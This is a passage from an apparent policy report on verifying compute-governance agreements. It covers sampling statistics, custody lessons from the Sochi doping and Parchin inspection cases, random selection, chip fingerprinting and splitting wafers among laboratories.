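The formula assumes that every sampled device reaches the test bench. Suppose the operator tries to swap every compromised device that testers select, and a share *s* of those swaps goes unnoticed. A compromised device then leads to detection only if testers select it and notice the swap, so *p* becomes *p*(1 − *s*). To restore the original odds of detection, the sampling rate must rise by a factor of 1/(1 − *s*). The last column assumes a hypothetical output of a million devices a year.

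| Share of swaps that go unnoticed (*s*) | Chance of catching 1,000 compromised devices at 1 in 1,000 | Sampling rate needed to get back to 63% | Samples a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 1 in 500 | 2,000 |
| 0.9 | 9.5% | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |

Even the number of samples in the first row is higher than the 600 or so nuclear material samples a year that the IAEA was analysing in 2016. An inspectorate with poor custody would need ten times the laboratory capacity to learn as much as one with perfect custody.

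Taking more samples helps the inspector because the operator must make more swaps, each of which might fail. If testers sample one device in a thousand, they select on average one of the thousand compromised devices. In about 74% of cases they select one or none, so the operator needs at most one successful swap to hide the whole batch. If testers sample one in a hundred, they select about ten compromised devices, and an operator whose swaps succeed nine times in ten would succeed at all ten swaps only 35% of the time.

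These figures assume that testers choose devices at random and independently of each other, recognise every compromised device that reaches them, and treat a swap they notice as seriously as a violation. If they recognise only half of the compromised devices, the odds are the same as if half the swaps went unnoticed.

When inspectors sample wafers, the draws are probably not independent, because inspectors take all the dies on a wafer together. At 60 dies to a wafer, a thousand accelerator dies fit on about 17 wafers. If inspectors take one wafer in a thousand, their chance of taking any of those 17 is under 2%, even with perfect custody. The 63% figure applies to finished devices that testers draw one at a time.

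The assumption most likely to fail is that each swap succeeds or fails independently. An operator that has found a weak point will use it every time, and it may always work. If there is a 50% chance that the operator has a route that always works, the chance of catching the batch falls to about 32%, and no number of extra samples can raise it above 50%. Extra samples can make up for swaps that sometimes fail, but not for a route that always works, so the inspectorate would have to find and close that route.

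The inspectorate can't directly observe *s*, the share of swaps that nobody notices, but it could estimate it by hiring people to attempt swaps. If they made 20 attempts and inspectors noticed all 20, the inspectorate could be 95% confident that *s* was below about 14%, and so that the chance of catching the batch was at least 58%. That holds only if the hired team is as capable as the operator and tries the same stages. An operator will choose the weakest of the six stages, so good results at the other five are weak evidence of a low *s*.

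### Sochi, 2014

The best-documented case of large-scale substitution comes from sport. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, doping control officers split each athlete's urine between an A bottle for testing and a B bottle kept in reserve. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor who investigated for the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), described in *The Independent Person 2nd Report* (McLaren, 2016) how Russian officials replaced the urine in both bottles.

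The decoy was the athlete's own clean urine. Months before the Games, a state sports-training centre collected it from a list of protected athletes, and the Moscow anti-doping laboratory confirmed that it was clean. Russia's security service, the FSB, stored it in a building next to the Sochi laboratory. Grigory Rodchenkov, who directed the Moscow and Sochi laboratories, took part in the swaps at night, after the foreign staff had gone home.

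Several custody measures existed on paper. Bottles carried numbers instead of names, but the athletes passed on their numbers, so the officials knew which bottles to take. An FSB officer posing as a maintenance engineer had clearance to move around the building. Because only one laboratory employee could enter the room that held the B bottles, and he belonged to the scheme, the conspirators had nobody else to recruit or deceive.

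The reserve sample at Sochi failed for a related reason. A reserve protects against a corrupt or careless first analysis only if someone other than the first laboratory holds it, and the same laboratory held both bottles.

DNA analysis could not detect a genuine decoy, which in this case was the athlete's own clean urine. McLaren had the DNA in 16 samples compared with other samples from the same athletes, and the DNA matched wherever the urine came from the clean store. The exceptions were athletes whom officials had added to the protected list late, and for whom the store held little or no urine. Among 12 of these athletes, two women ice hockey players had samples that contained male DNA. The identity check exposed the swap only where officials lacked genuine decoys, and a fab that makes compliant wafers every day is unlikely to run out of them.

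Rodchenkov's confession exposed the scheme. He left Russia in November 2015 and told his story to the *New York Times* in May 2016, more than two years after the Games. Investigators did not examine the bottles for supporting evidence until then.

The most telling evidence was the amount of salt in the urine. When an athlete gave a sample, officers at the collection point recorded its specific gravity, a measure of how concentrated it is. The stored urine often had a different value, and Rodchenkov said that he added salt or water to match the record. McLaren's medical expert found six samples with more salt than a human body could produce and two with too little. The attempt to match a simple measurement, taken outside the laboratory's control, had left a trace. Measuring a wafer at selection could work the same way, and a wafer is much harder to adjust than urine.

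The IOC (2017), which runs the Olympics, later had the University of Lausanne examine 127 of the bottles. The Lausanne team first established what marks manufacture and normal closing leave inside a cap, so that it could recognise the marks of forced opening. It found several such marks on 25 bottles, isolated marks that were not conclusive on 18, and none on 84. Separate analysis found impossibly high sodium in 13 samples. The two sets overlap only partly:

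| | Several tampering marks | Isolated marks | No marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossibly high sodium | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Normal sodium | 15 | 16 | 83 |

Checking only the caps would have missed, or been inconclusive about, three samples that someone had certainly altered, and checking only the sodium would have missed 15 bottles that someone had very probably opened. McLaren's expert had found scratches on all 96 of the Olympic B bottles he examined from protected athletes. The Lausanne figures are safer to rely on, because that team allowed for marks with innocent causes and had a second group of examiners review its conclusions without knowing the first group's results.

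Russian officials accepted that individuals had broken the rules but denied that the state had organised the violations. Experts working for Russia's Investigative Committee disputed that anyone could open the bottles without damaging them. The IOC's commission confirmed the tampering but found no independent evidence that the highest state authorities knew of it.

Accreditation gave little protection. WADA suspended the Moscow laboratory's accreditation in November 2013, but in January 2014 it authorised the Sochi laboratory, under the same director, to test for the Games. According to the IOC, Russia's deputy prime minister Vitaly Mutko later pointed out that WADA had congratulated the Sochi laboratory on its efficiency. Accreditation mostly examines technical skill, which the laboratory's staff had and used to prepare the decoys.

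After the Games, the Moscow laboratory kept swapping between 5 and 20 samples a month. WADA also began requiring laboratories to report each sample's steroid profile, which stays fairly stable in a healthy athlete, so a substitute now also had to match the athlete's history. But the laboratory entered the profiles itself, and it left some blank and falsified others. The specific gravity at Sochi was a better check because the laboratory did not record it.

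In December 2014 WADA ordered the Moscow laboratory to keep its samples and planned a surprise visit to collect them. By McLaren's account, the sports ministry learned of the visit from the team's visa applications. The IOC, citing an earlier inquiry, says WADA itself had informed Rodchenkov. Before the team arrived, the laboratory swapped samples from a list of 37 that it knew to be positive. It also destroyed 1,417 older samples, which it had already kept for the required 90 days.

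WADA eventually removed 3,571 samples, including 26 of the 37, and 25 of those 26 showed signs of tampering. Any host state that issues visas to chip inspectors would get the same early warning. Inspectors could avoid giving it by holding long-term visas or living near the fab. The agreement could also forbid destroying any sample without the inspectorate's consent.

Proving that swaps took place was easier than proving that particular athletes took part. Of the 39 athletes who appealed, 28 won outright, according to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (2018). The judges held that the IOC had to show each athlete's knowing part in the scheme, not just that the scheme existed. The IOC managed this in Aleksandr Zubkov's case. His samples contained impossible amounts of salt, and the DNA was his own, so he must have supplied clean urine in advance.

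An inspectorate's task would be easier in one respect, because it would be accusing a single operator, and one proven swap would be enough to implicate that operator. The reasoning in Zubkov's case would also apply. If a die failed its fingerprint check but was still found to be a genuine compliant product of the fab, the operator would be the main suspect, because it has the readiest supply of such dies. The operator could reply that someone at the laboratory had bought a compliant chip and planted it, so the inspectorate would also have to show when the swap happened.

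### Parchin, 2015

The Sochi swaps happened in the laboratory, while the dispute over Parchin was about how samples were collected. The IAEA suspected that Iran might have tested explosive triggers for nuclear weapons at Parchin and wanted swipe samples from one building. The IAEA's own experts usually take such samples, according to CBS News' *IAEA chief defends controversial Iran inspection technique*, but at Parchin Iranian staff wiped the surfaces.

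A spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation said its experts had taken samples for the IAEA "in the absence of IAEA inspectors", The Jordan Times' *Iran took samples for IAEA at suspect military site* reported. Critics objected that the suspect was collecting the evidence. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, said he knew of no other case in which a country under investigation for possible weapons work had used its own people to take environmental samples, according to the Juneau Empire's *UN agency*.

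The IAEA's head, Yukiya Amano, answered the criticism on 21 September 2015. In *IAEA Director General's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran*, he said that the agency sometimes lets a state's representatives help with its work, in a way that does not compromise verification. He said that the Iranians had taken the samples at places of interest to the agency, under its responsibility and monitoring, and that it could confirm the samples were authentic. His deputy, Tero Varjoranta, said that the agency had monitored the sampling with video and still cameras and GPS tracking. According to Radio Zamaneh's *Nuclear agency approves sample protocols at Iranian site*, Varjoranta also said that a country's own citizens had collected samples in 40 other instances.

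Heinonen was talking only about countries suspected of weapons work, so Varjoranta's figure doesn't really rebut his point. A state with nothing to hide has little reason to swap a cloth, and 40 uneventful cases in such states would be weak evidence about a state that might swap one. The cameras are a stronger reply. If the IAEA controlled them, chose the surfaces and could follow each cloth from the wall to the sealed bag, a swap would have been difficult whoever held the cloth. It isn't clear from the public accounts how complete the cameras' view was, and nobody outside the arrangement could check it.

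Even with a perfect view of the swiping, the agency could have missed evidence that builders had removed before the selection. Iran would not have needed to swap any samples in that case. Amano said that extensive work at the site since early 2012 had undermined the agency's ability to verify what had happened there. When he entered the building the day before his remarks, he saw signs of recent renovation and no equipment.

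Chip inspectors would often be in the IAEA's position at Parchin, watching through a window or a camera while the operator's staff handle the wafer. This could be good enough if the inspectorate supplies the cameras, chooses the wafer itself, and keeps it in view from then on. The operator would still have had the days before the visit to decide which wafers were in the building.

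## Choosing a wafer or die and recording its identity

Between the time the inspector names a wafer and the time they take hold of it, the operator could replace it with a decoy. The operator knows which wafer to replace, and the inspector has not yet recorded anything the decoy would have to match. A good procedure shortens this interval and keeps the wafer in the inspector's view for as much of it as possible. The procedure below is based on reasoning about how fabs work and on arms-control practice.

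### Between naming and possession

Automated delivery of the carrier probably takes several minutes, and the inspector sees little of it. The operator's software could send the carrier past another machine on the way, and only the operator's log would show the detour.

Clean-room rules lengthen the interval between naming a wafer and reaching it. Visitors must change into suits, hoods and gloves and be escorted. Fabs commonly restrict phones and cameras, and staff clean any instrument before it goes in. An inspector who names a wafer in a meeting room and then goes to change could give the operator half an hour's notice. Inspectors should change first, stand where the carrier will arrive, test their instruments, and only then name a wafer.

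Closed carriers could let inspectors avoid some of these rules. The inspectorate could have a small room at the edge of the fab, with a port that opens carriers in filtered air, so that the wafers come to its instruments. The operator's staff could tamper with the instruments between visits, so inspectors would bring a reference chip each time and test the instruments on it.

Inspectors can also ask for a freeze like the one used in New START, the US–Russian treaty on strategic nuclear weapons. Under *New START Annex Inspections*, inspectors read identifying numbers from the non-deployed missiles that were at a site when pre-inspection restrictions took effect, so that moment fixed the set of items to check. Freezing a whole fab would ruin wafers, because some production steps must follow others within hours. Freezing a store of finished wafers for a morning would cost much less.

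A freeze helps only if the host state admits the inspectors. The United States judged Russia non-compliant with New START in January 2023 for refusing to facilitate inspections, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* (2024). Russia suspended its participation the next month.

### Drawing at random

Choosing a sample at random requires a list of the items to draw from. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that inspectors can confirm that the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there. The chip tracking proposed in *How to Catch a GPU* would create such a record. Inside a fab, the operator's production database already links each wafer number to a lot, a product and a production step.

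The operator gives the inspector a copy of the list of lots on arrival, before anyone selects a lot. Both sides also keep the file's digest, a short number computed from its contents that changes if anyone edits the file. The operator then can't remove a lot unnoticed after learning which one the inspector wants.

Neither side should control the draw, so each can write a number and put it in an envelope. They then open both envelopes, add the numbers, and take the remainder after dividing by the number of items on the list. With 80 carriers numbered 0 to 79, the numbers 53 and 61 add to 114, which leaves a remainder of 34, so the inspectors take carrier 34. As long as one side picks its number at random and keeps it secret, the result is random whatever the other side picks.

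The operator's own wafer numbers are more useful when the inspector names the wafer late. If the inspector names a prohibited wafer and the operator brings a compliant one, the engraved number will be wrong unless the operator has prepared a compliant duplicate with the same number. Because the operator can't predict which wafer the inspector will name, it would need a duplicate for every prohibited wafer in the store. It could instead engrave the number during delivery, which is another reason to keep delivery short.

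Inspectors must not let the operator reject a carrier they have drawn. Suppose 10 of 80 carriers hold prohibited wafers, so a single random draw finds one 12.5% of the time. If the operator can claim once that a carrier is stuck and have inspectors draw another, it will do so only when the first carrier holds prohibited wafers. The chance of finding one then falls to about 1.4%. Inspectors should wait for the stuck carrier and also draw an extra one.

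Some explanations for a missing wafer will be true. Dieter Rathei of the software firm DR Yield says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Fingerprinting Chips for Traceability* that wafers leave their lot for extra processing or rework. If the chosen slot in the carrier is empty, the inspector should go to wherever the production record places the wafer.

Inspectors who sample only from the operator's list will miss any lot the operator left off it, so they also need to pick a few carriers on the factory floor and check that each one is on the list.

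Random sampling also finds violations slowly if compliant items vastly outnumber non-compliant ones, as Baker notes. This would make it harder to detect a few non-compliant accelerator wafers at a fab that mostly makes phone wafers. Inspectors could compensate by sampling each product line separately and taking more samples from the lines that could make AI chips.

### Where in production to sample

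The same draw could take place at several points in production. The comparison below is based on reasoning from ordinary industry practice and assumes about 60 accelerator dies per wafer.

| Sampling point | Access | Disruption | Value lost | Ease of substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly processed wafer | Deep inside the production floor | High: the rest of the lot waits and risks contamination | One wafer, at part of its final cost | Harder: the decoy must be at the same production step |
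| Finished wafer | Store at the end of the line | Low | About 60 dies, some of them defective | Easy if compliant wafers are in the same store |
| Tested wafer | Test floor, sometimes at another company | Low | About 60 dies, and the operator knows which ones work | Somewhat harder: each die may carry an electronic identity |
| Cut die | Cutting or packaging plant | Low | One die | Very easy by hand |
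| Packaged chip | Packaging plant or warehouse | Very low | One die and its memory | Easy by hand, though a laboratory can power the chip and compare its electrical fingerprint |

Tested wafers are probably the best default for checking which design a fab makes, because the circuit is complete, the dies are still together, and each die may hold an identity that a laboratory can read later. Partly processed wafers, which Wasil and colleagues suggested inspecting, are better for learning what a line is making before the operator can hide it, but taking each sample would disrupt the fab far more. Checking a governance mechanism outside the die still requires the finished device.

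Inspectors could reduce the operator's loss by taking dies that failed the electrical test. These have the same layout as working dies and are worth almost nothing to the operator. But the operator decides which dies to mark as failed, and it could print a compliant design at those positions by changing masks between exposures. Inspectors would therefore have to take some working dies too.

### Time of check versus time of use

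Checking an item in one place and relying on it in another leaves a gap that computer scientists call "time of check versus time of use" (TOCTOU). Andrew Huang, an independent hardware researcher who wants people to be able to check the chips in their own devices, applied the idea to chips in *Trustable Hardware as a TOCTOU Problem* (2020). A laboratory can verify a chip, but it is far from the buyer and under different management, so the buyer may receive a different chip. Huang compares this to checking a file's digest on a server and then downloading and running the file.

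A chip inspection has the same gap, but the steps come in a different order. The inspector chooses the chip at the fab, and the laboratory checks it weeks later. Software users can close the gap by computing the digest of the copy they are about to run, but chips have no easy equivalent. According to *Open Source is Insufficient to Solve Trust Problems in Hardware*, verifying a chip's construction down to the transistors typically destroys it.

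*Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes alternatives to infrared inspection. An electron microscope shows individual transistors, but only after the metal above them is removed. Ordinary X-rays show the size of a die but little of its circuit. X-ray ptychography, a more powerful technique, can map the transistors without damage, but it needs a light source the size of a building. Sending the chip to that source and back exposes it to what Huang calls "evil courier" attacks.

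Inspectors at a fab need only a quick measurement that doesn't damage the wafer and that the laboratory can repeat before it starts cutting. If the two measurements agree, the laboratory can assume it has the right item and begin the slow analysis. The match matters because conclusive analysis takes so long. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) reports that the industry usually applies such analysis only to small samples, high-risk lots or parts already under suspicion.

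### Numbers and maps

Fabs laser-engrave each wafer with a number, typically 18 characters long, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Basler's *ID Reading and Traceability in Semiconductor Manufacturing* describes cameras that read this number at the wafer's edge and read barcodes on the carriers. Cutting separates the dies from the engraved number, so many digital chips also carry an electronic chip ID, which the test program writes into permanent memory before cutting. This ID contains the lot, the wafer number and the die's position on the wafer.

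Some plants also mark the back of each die. Semiconductor Digest's *Die Traceability* explains how such records let a manufacturer trace a faulty packaged chip back to its place on a wafer. The packaging company UTAC stores position data on its own servers and puts a two-dimensional barcode on the finished package, according to its *Die Level Traceability Application Note* (2023).

These records exist to help manufacturers find production faults, and the manufacturer or its contractors control all of them. In SEMI's *Silicon Provenance* (2026), Prabhu Jayanna of the chip designer AMD argues for outside audits, so that provenance data don't depend only on the company's own claims. An audit could catch inconsistent records, but not a decoy whose records the operator had kept consistent from the start.

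Defect maps are harder to forge. Fabs scan wafers for particles and printing faults and store the coordinates, and the pattern of faults differs from wafer to wafer. The operator's machines make the maps, though, so inspectors would need their own photographs or scan. Later layers can bury a defect, and shipping can add new particles, so a laboratory should compare only faults inside the finished structure. There seems to be no published error rate for recognising a chip sample this way.

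### Surface texture

Surface texture can identify an object without any added mark. The European Commission's research centre tested this on steel cylinders of uranium hexafluoride. *Laser based Monitoring of UF6 cylinders* (2009) describes a system in which an inspector uses a portable laser unit to record the fine surface structure of the cylinders the plant will use over the coming months. A fixed unit in a corridor then identifies each cylinder as it passes, with no inspector present, and video cameras cover the same corridor.

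A fab could use the same two steps. Inspectors would record a batch of wafers on one visit, and a fixed reader would check them at the end of the line. The operator would then have much less opportunity to swap a wafer after inspectors named it, because the inspectorate would already have a record of its texture. But the texture would have to survive hundreds of coating, etching and polishing steps. Manufacturers also usually grind a wafer from about 775 micrometres thick to 300 or less before cutting it, which destroys any texture recorded on its back.

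The surface texture of a wafer's engraved number might help identify the wafer. *Coherent scanning interferometry for copper canister authentication and applied forensics* examines whether tiny scratches at the bottom of engraved characters can identify copper canisters for spent nuclear fuel. The optical method measures height differences of less than a nanometre. Laser-engraved pits in silicon probably vary too, but no published work appears to have tested whether they could identify a wafer after processing.

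The best published identification rate from a factory is for metal parts. Fraunhofer IPM's *Track & Trace via Fingerprint* reports 99.95% correct identification of small polished parts at a Bosch plant, in 30,000 random samples of 100,000 parts each. Taking and encoding an image takes seconds, according to Fraunhofer IPM's *Track & Trace Fingerprint*, and the method has worked on plastics, aluminium, cast iron and varnish. An inspectorate would have an easier matching task than Bosch, since it only has to check whether one wafer matches one record, but it may also face attempts to fool the camera, which Bosch did not.

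### Electrical fingerprints

Each cell of SRAM, a common type of memory, settles to 0 or 1 when the power comes on. Random differences between transistors determine the value most cells take, so the start-up pattern differs from chip to chip and can serve as a fingerprint. Semiconductor Engineering reports that these fingerprints commonly use 256 or 1,024 bytes of memory. Some cells are so evenly balanced that their values change between readings, so software has to correct for this noise.

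Two different chips should disagree on about 4,096 of the 8,192 bits in a 1,024-byte pattern, with a standard deviation of about 45. If 5% of the bits flip between two readings of one chip, those readings disagree on about 410. An inspectorate that treated two readings as the same chip when they disagreed on fewer than 2,048 bits would almost never confuse two chips by chance, provided the cells are independent.

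A cheating operator could try to forge a die's SRAM fingerprint rather than rely on a chance match. In SEMI's *Stopping Counterfeits with Physics* (2026), Bertrand Cambou of High Entropy Security warns that people who study a chip's responses can sometimes replicate or approximate its fingerprint. He suggests "liveness" tests, which look for the natural drift of a real device across repeated measurements. Inspectors would also have to trust the equipment that powers the die, which for an uncut wafer is probably the operator's test machine.

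Published error rates for related devices vary widely. *Authentication of optical physical unclonable functions based on single-pixel detection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the chance of accepting a fake can be as low as about 1 in 10^28 for tags that scatter laser light. For chips that process light, *Quantum-Secure Physical Unclonable Function enabled by Silicon Photonics Integrated Circuits* (2026) reports 5,000 simulated attempts by an attacker who has a chip from the same wafer, a position close to the operator's. That design would wrongly reject a genuine chip about once in 1,000 sessions.

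At that rate, an inspectorate that checked 100 samples a year would have about a 10% chance each year of at least one false mismatch. It should therefore repeat the measurement, preferably on different equipment, before accusing the operator of a swap.

### Infrared imaging through the back

Silicon is opaque to visible light but becomes transparent at wavelengths between about 1,000 and 1,100 nanometres. Ordinary camera sensors can detect light in part of that range. In Huang's method, called IRIS, the chip can stay on its circuit board. An infrared lamp shines through the exposed back of the chip, and a camera without its usual infrared filter photographs the reflection from the lowest metal layers.

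Huang's 2023 images had a resolution of about 1.1 to 1.9 micrometres per pixel, near the limit for that light. At that scale a viewer can count memory blocks, data converters and other large units. Huang says the method can determine the size of a memory block to within a few rows or columns, even on processes below 10 nanometres. Individual logic gates on modern processes are too small to see.

Huang later automated the method and reports in *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates* that the machine images whole chips in minutes, at a rate of seconds per square millimetre. On a 130-nanometre chip, it could plausibly count the gates. On a 22-nanometre chip, it could rule out additions of more than a couple of dozen flip-flops, the circuits that store single bits. On the most advanced processes, Huang expects that an addition may need hundreds of gates for the method to detect it reliably.

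The method shows little of the upper wiring and can't show changes to the silicon's doping, the impurities that set how a transistor behaves. Huang cites a 2013 paper by Becker and colleagues on hidden sabotage through doping changes. Metal on the back of the chip blocks the light, so the method can't work on chips that receive their power from the back, as Huang confirmed in a reply to a reader. Some of the newest processes use this design.

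Uncut wafers are also harder to inspect because they are thicker. Huang estimates that 0.3 mm of silicon passes about 10% of light at 1,000 nanometres. A full 0.775 mm wafer would pass roughly 0.3%, so inspectors would need the longer wavelengths that Huang's lamps use, 1,050 to 1,070 nanometres. Ridges from grinding also blur the image, and Huang recommends polishing the back of any chip meant for this kind of inspection.

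Every die of one design gives nearly the same infrared image, so the image mostly identifies the design. Huang calls the reflected pattern a "cheap thumbprint", weaker than a digital digest because no two physical readings are identical. It can still be enough for a custody check, because the operator gains nothing by swapping one prohibited die for another of the same design, and a compliant accelerator with fewer computing blocks would look different from the prohibited one. If the compliant and prohibited chips differ only in their upper wiring, or in a small weakened mechanism, the inspector needs a fingerprint of the individual wafer or die. The grinding ridges that blur Huang's pictures might provide one, though he doesn't test this.

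| Record | Survives cutting | Survives shipping | Published error rate | Who controls the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engraved wafer number | No | Yes | None for deliberate duplicates | Operator |
| Electronic chip ID | Yes | Yes | None for deliberate duplicates | Operator or test company |
| Photograph or defect map | Only for faults inside the die | Mostly | None known for chip samples | Operator, unless inspectors make their own |
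| Surface texture | Not on the back if the plant grinds it later | Yes, if nothing rubs the surface | 99.95% correct on metal parts | Inspectorate |
| SRAM start-up pattern | Yes | Yes | About 1 false rejection in 1,000 for a related optical chip | Inspectorate, if it trusts the test equipment |
| Infrared image | Yes for the layout | Yes | None known | Inspectorate |

### One selection, minute by minute

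In this hypothetical visit, the store for tested wafers holds 80 carriers with 25 wafers each. The times are assumptions, except for the imaging rate, which fits Huang's "seconds per square millimetre".

| Time | Action | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The operator stops carriers leaving the store and hands over its list | 2,000 wafer numbers, with a digest for each side |
| 09:05 | Inspectors change, go to the delivery port and test their instruments | Images of their own reference chip |
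| 09:50 | The operator sends a trial carrier to the port | Normal delivery time: 4 minutes |
| 10:00 | Both sides open their envelopes, and the result is carrier 34 | Both numbers, signed |
| 10:05 | The carrier arrives | Arrival time and barcode |
| 10:06 | Inspectors read all 25 engraved numbers with their own camera | Comparison with the list |
| 10:08 | A second draw picks slot 17 | Both numbers, signed |
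| 10:09 | The port's robot lifts the wafer onto the inspectors' microscope | Continuous video from here on |
| 10:10 | Inspectors photograph the pits of the engraved number | Close-up images |
| 10:13 | Inspectors take infrared images of three patches, 180 square millimetres in all, at 5 seconds each | Images and positions |
| 10:30 | An inspector puts the wafer into the inspectorate's container and seals it | Container and seal numbers, and a digest of all images |

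The operator has the named carrier out of the inspectors' sight for five minutes. To swap the wafers in that time, it would need a substitute carrier with matching numbers on all 25 wafers, because it doesn't yet know which slot the inspectors will draw. It would have more time if it could predict the draw or delay the delivery. If the delivery took 15 minutes, against 4 in the trial, the inspectors would have reason to record the delay, take the wafer anyway and draw another carrier.

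Imaging is the slowest step. At 5 seconds per square millimetre, a 300 mm wafer would take about four days, so inspectors image only patches of it. They choose the patches once the wafer is on the microscope, so the operator can't prepare a decoy that matches only in those places.

The inspectorate has to keep the images as well as the digest, because two readings of the same surface never agree exactly and the laboratory needs the originals for comparison. The operator may object that the images reveal its customer's design. As a compromise, the two sides could encrypt the images so that opening them requires a key from each, and agree on a way to open them if the operator withholds its key.

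## Splitting a sample so that a result can be checked again

Inspectors leave the fab with one sealed wafer whose identity both sides have recorded. If a laboratory later reports a prohibited chip, the operator will probably dispute the finding, but the analysis will already have ruined the tested die. Inspectors therefore need to divide the sample before any analysis, so that someone else can check the result on another part.

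The United Nations adopted rules for splitting samples after a dispute over missile warheads in Iraq. According to a UN report (United Nations, 2005), the UN inspection body, UNMOVIC, decided that at least two approved outside laboratories would analyse each sample independently. Iraq would get one portion, and UNMOVIC would keep another as a reference. A chip inspectorate could divide a wafer in the same way.

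A host state that distrusts the laboratories can commission its own analysis of its portion of the sample. But a host state that is helping its fab cheat could swap that portion for compliant dies and then announce a contradictory result. Both sides should therefore seal the portion, and an inspector should be present when the host state opens it.

The reserve is useful in a dispute and when laboratory methods improve. In the early 1990s UN inspectors sampled equipment at Al Hakam, an Iraqi factory. A single laboratory analysed the samples and reported finding nothing. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents there. The United Nations concluded that inspectors should use more than one laboratory and keep samples until more sensitive methods exist. It conceded that the methods of the time might have found little no matter how many samples the inspectors took.

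### Dies as matched portions

A wafer can't be divided as evenly as urine or uranium powder, because each portion has to consist of whole dies. Whether one die can stand in for another depends on what the laboratory wants to know. If it wants to know which design the fab printed, two dies made from the same masks are good substitutes for each other, even if one doesn't work.

Each laboratory should receive several dies, because random defects make them differ. Suppose a laboratory finds a missing connection in the circuit that enforces a required control. A dust particle could have caused it, or the operator could have left it out on purpose. A connection left out of the mask would be missing from every die printed from it, whereas dust almost never hits the same spot twice. Checking that spot on two more dies would usually settle the question.

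Dies can also differ because the fab printed more than one design. One exposure covers at most 26 by 33 mm. An accelerator die can fill that area, but the same area can also hold six 10 by 10 mm dies with different designs. Chip companies often share wafers like this to split the cost of masks for prototypes. An operator could put a prohibited design at one of the six positions and a permitted design at the other five. If two laboratories each analysed one die drawn at random, there would be a 28% chance that exactly one of them found the prohibited design, and the operator could call that finding a mistake. Inspectors can prevent this by giving each laboratory dies from all six positions.

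Dies at the rim of the wafer have the same layout as the others, but deposition and etching are less even there, so layers may be thicker or lines narrower. These differences matter little when a laboratory counts computing blocks, but more when it measures line widths to work out which manufacturing process the fab used. Inspectors should compare rim dies only with other rim dies.

The hardest differences to see between dies are those the operator introduces after testing. Manufacturers blow tiny fuses on a die to switch off faulty blocks, replace bad rows of memory or lower its speed. Two dies with identical layouts can therefore become a fast product and a slow one, and only one of them might comply with an agreement that limits performance. Laboratories should read the fuse settings of every die before destroying any, and treat dies as equivalent in performance only if the settings match.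 The agreement also has to say whether blocks that are only switched off count towards a die's performance.

### How many dies a wafer gives

A common estimate for the number of whole dies on a wafer is

πd²/4S − πd/√(2S)

where *d* is the wafer's diameter and *S* is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge, and is the wafer's circumference divided by the diagonal of a square die.

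| Die area | Wafer area ÷ die area | Lost at the edge | Whole dies | Free of random defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 mm² | 88.4 | 23.6 | 64 | 29 |
| 100 mm² | 706.9 | 66.6 | 640 | 579 |

The last column assumes 0.1 defects per square centimetre, scattered at random, so the share of perfect dies is e^(−0.1*S*), with *S* in square centimetres. Fabs keep their actual defect densities secret. The 35 defective accelerator dies are still useful as samples, though some may not power up, which would prevent taking an electrical fingerprint.

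Of 64 dies this large, more than a third will touch the rim. If 24 do, that leaves 40 for careful comparison. Inspectors could divide these into eight groups of five neighbours and randomly assign one die from each group to each portion. Each portion then holds eight dies spread across the wafer, and the operator can't predict which portion any die will go to.

| Portion | Dies | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
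| First laboratory | 8 | Analysis |
| Second laboratory | 8 | Independent analysis |
| Host state | 8 | Its own analysis, from a jointly sealed package |
| Reserve for disputes | 8 | A further analysis if the results conflict or the operator objects |
| Long-term reserve | 8 | Methods that don't exist yet |
| Rim dies, shared between the laboratories | 24 | Practice |

Eight dies per portion is a guess, but fewer would be risky. Analysts often spoil a die or two while learning how fast the layers come off, so the rim dies are worth having. A wafer of 100 mm² dies provides many more to share. If each portion received eight complete exposures of six dies, the five portions would use 240 of the 640 dies, and the inspectorate could return the rest or destroy them with the operator watching.

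Taking a whole accelerator wafer is expensive for the operator. An inspectorate could take fewer dies, but only by cutting the wafer at the fab or the cutting plant, where the sample is easier to swap. Paying the operator for the whole wafer is probably cheaper.

### Who cuts the wafer

If the operator cuts the wafer, it has an opportunity to swap the sample. If the first laboratory cuts it, that laboratory briefly holds every portion, including the reserve, as the Sochi laboratory held both bottles. A better arrangement is for the inspectorate to cut the wafer on its own saw, with a representative of the host state present, before any laboratory receives a die. A wafer saw is an ordinary machine that fits in a small workshop.

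Normal cutting practice makes the work fairly easy to watch. Technicians stick the wafer to an adhesive film stretched across a metal frame, and the saw cuts through the silicon but not through the film. The dies stay in their places until someone lifts them off. The procedure could run as follows:

1. Both sides open the container, and inspectors compare the wafer with the images they took at selection.
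2. Inspectors image every die in infrared. At 5 seconds per square millimetre this takes about three days for 64 accelerator dies, and it would reveal a die with a different arrangement of large blocks.
3. A technician mounts and cuts the wafer under continuous video, and inspectors photograph the frame before and after.
4. Both sides draw which die goes to which portion, using sealed numbers as they did at the fab.
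5. The technician lifts the dies one portion at a time into numbered trays, and both sides sign a map of where each die came from.
6. Inspectors seal each portion separately.

The draw comes after the cutting so that nobody can damage or prepare particular dies knowing they will go to the reserve. The technician can also skip the usual grinding to preserve any surface texture that inspectors recorded on the back.

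A simpler method is to cut the wafer into quarters and leave the dies in each quarter joined. Manufacturing differences mostly run from the centre of a wafer outwards, so the quarters would be fairly well matched. A quarter with 16 accelerator dies on it is also much harder to hide or swap than a single die. But this method makes only four portions. An operator could also print a different design on one side of the wafer, so inspectors would still have to image every die first.

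### What the remains can prove

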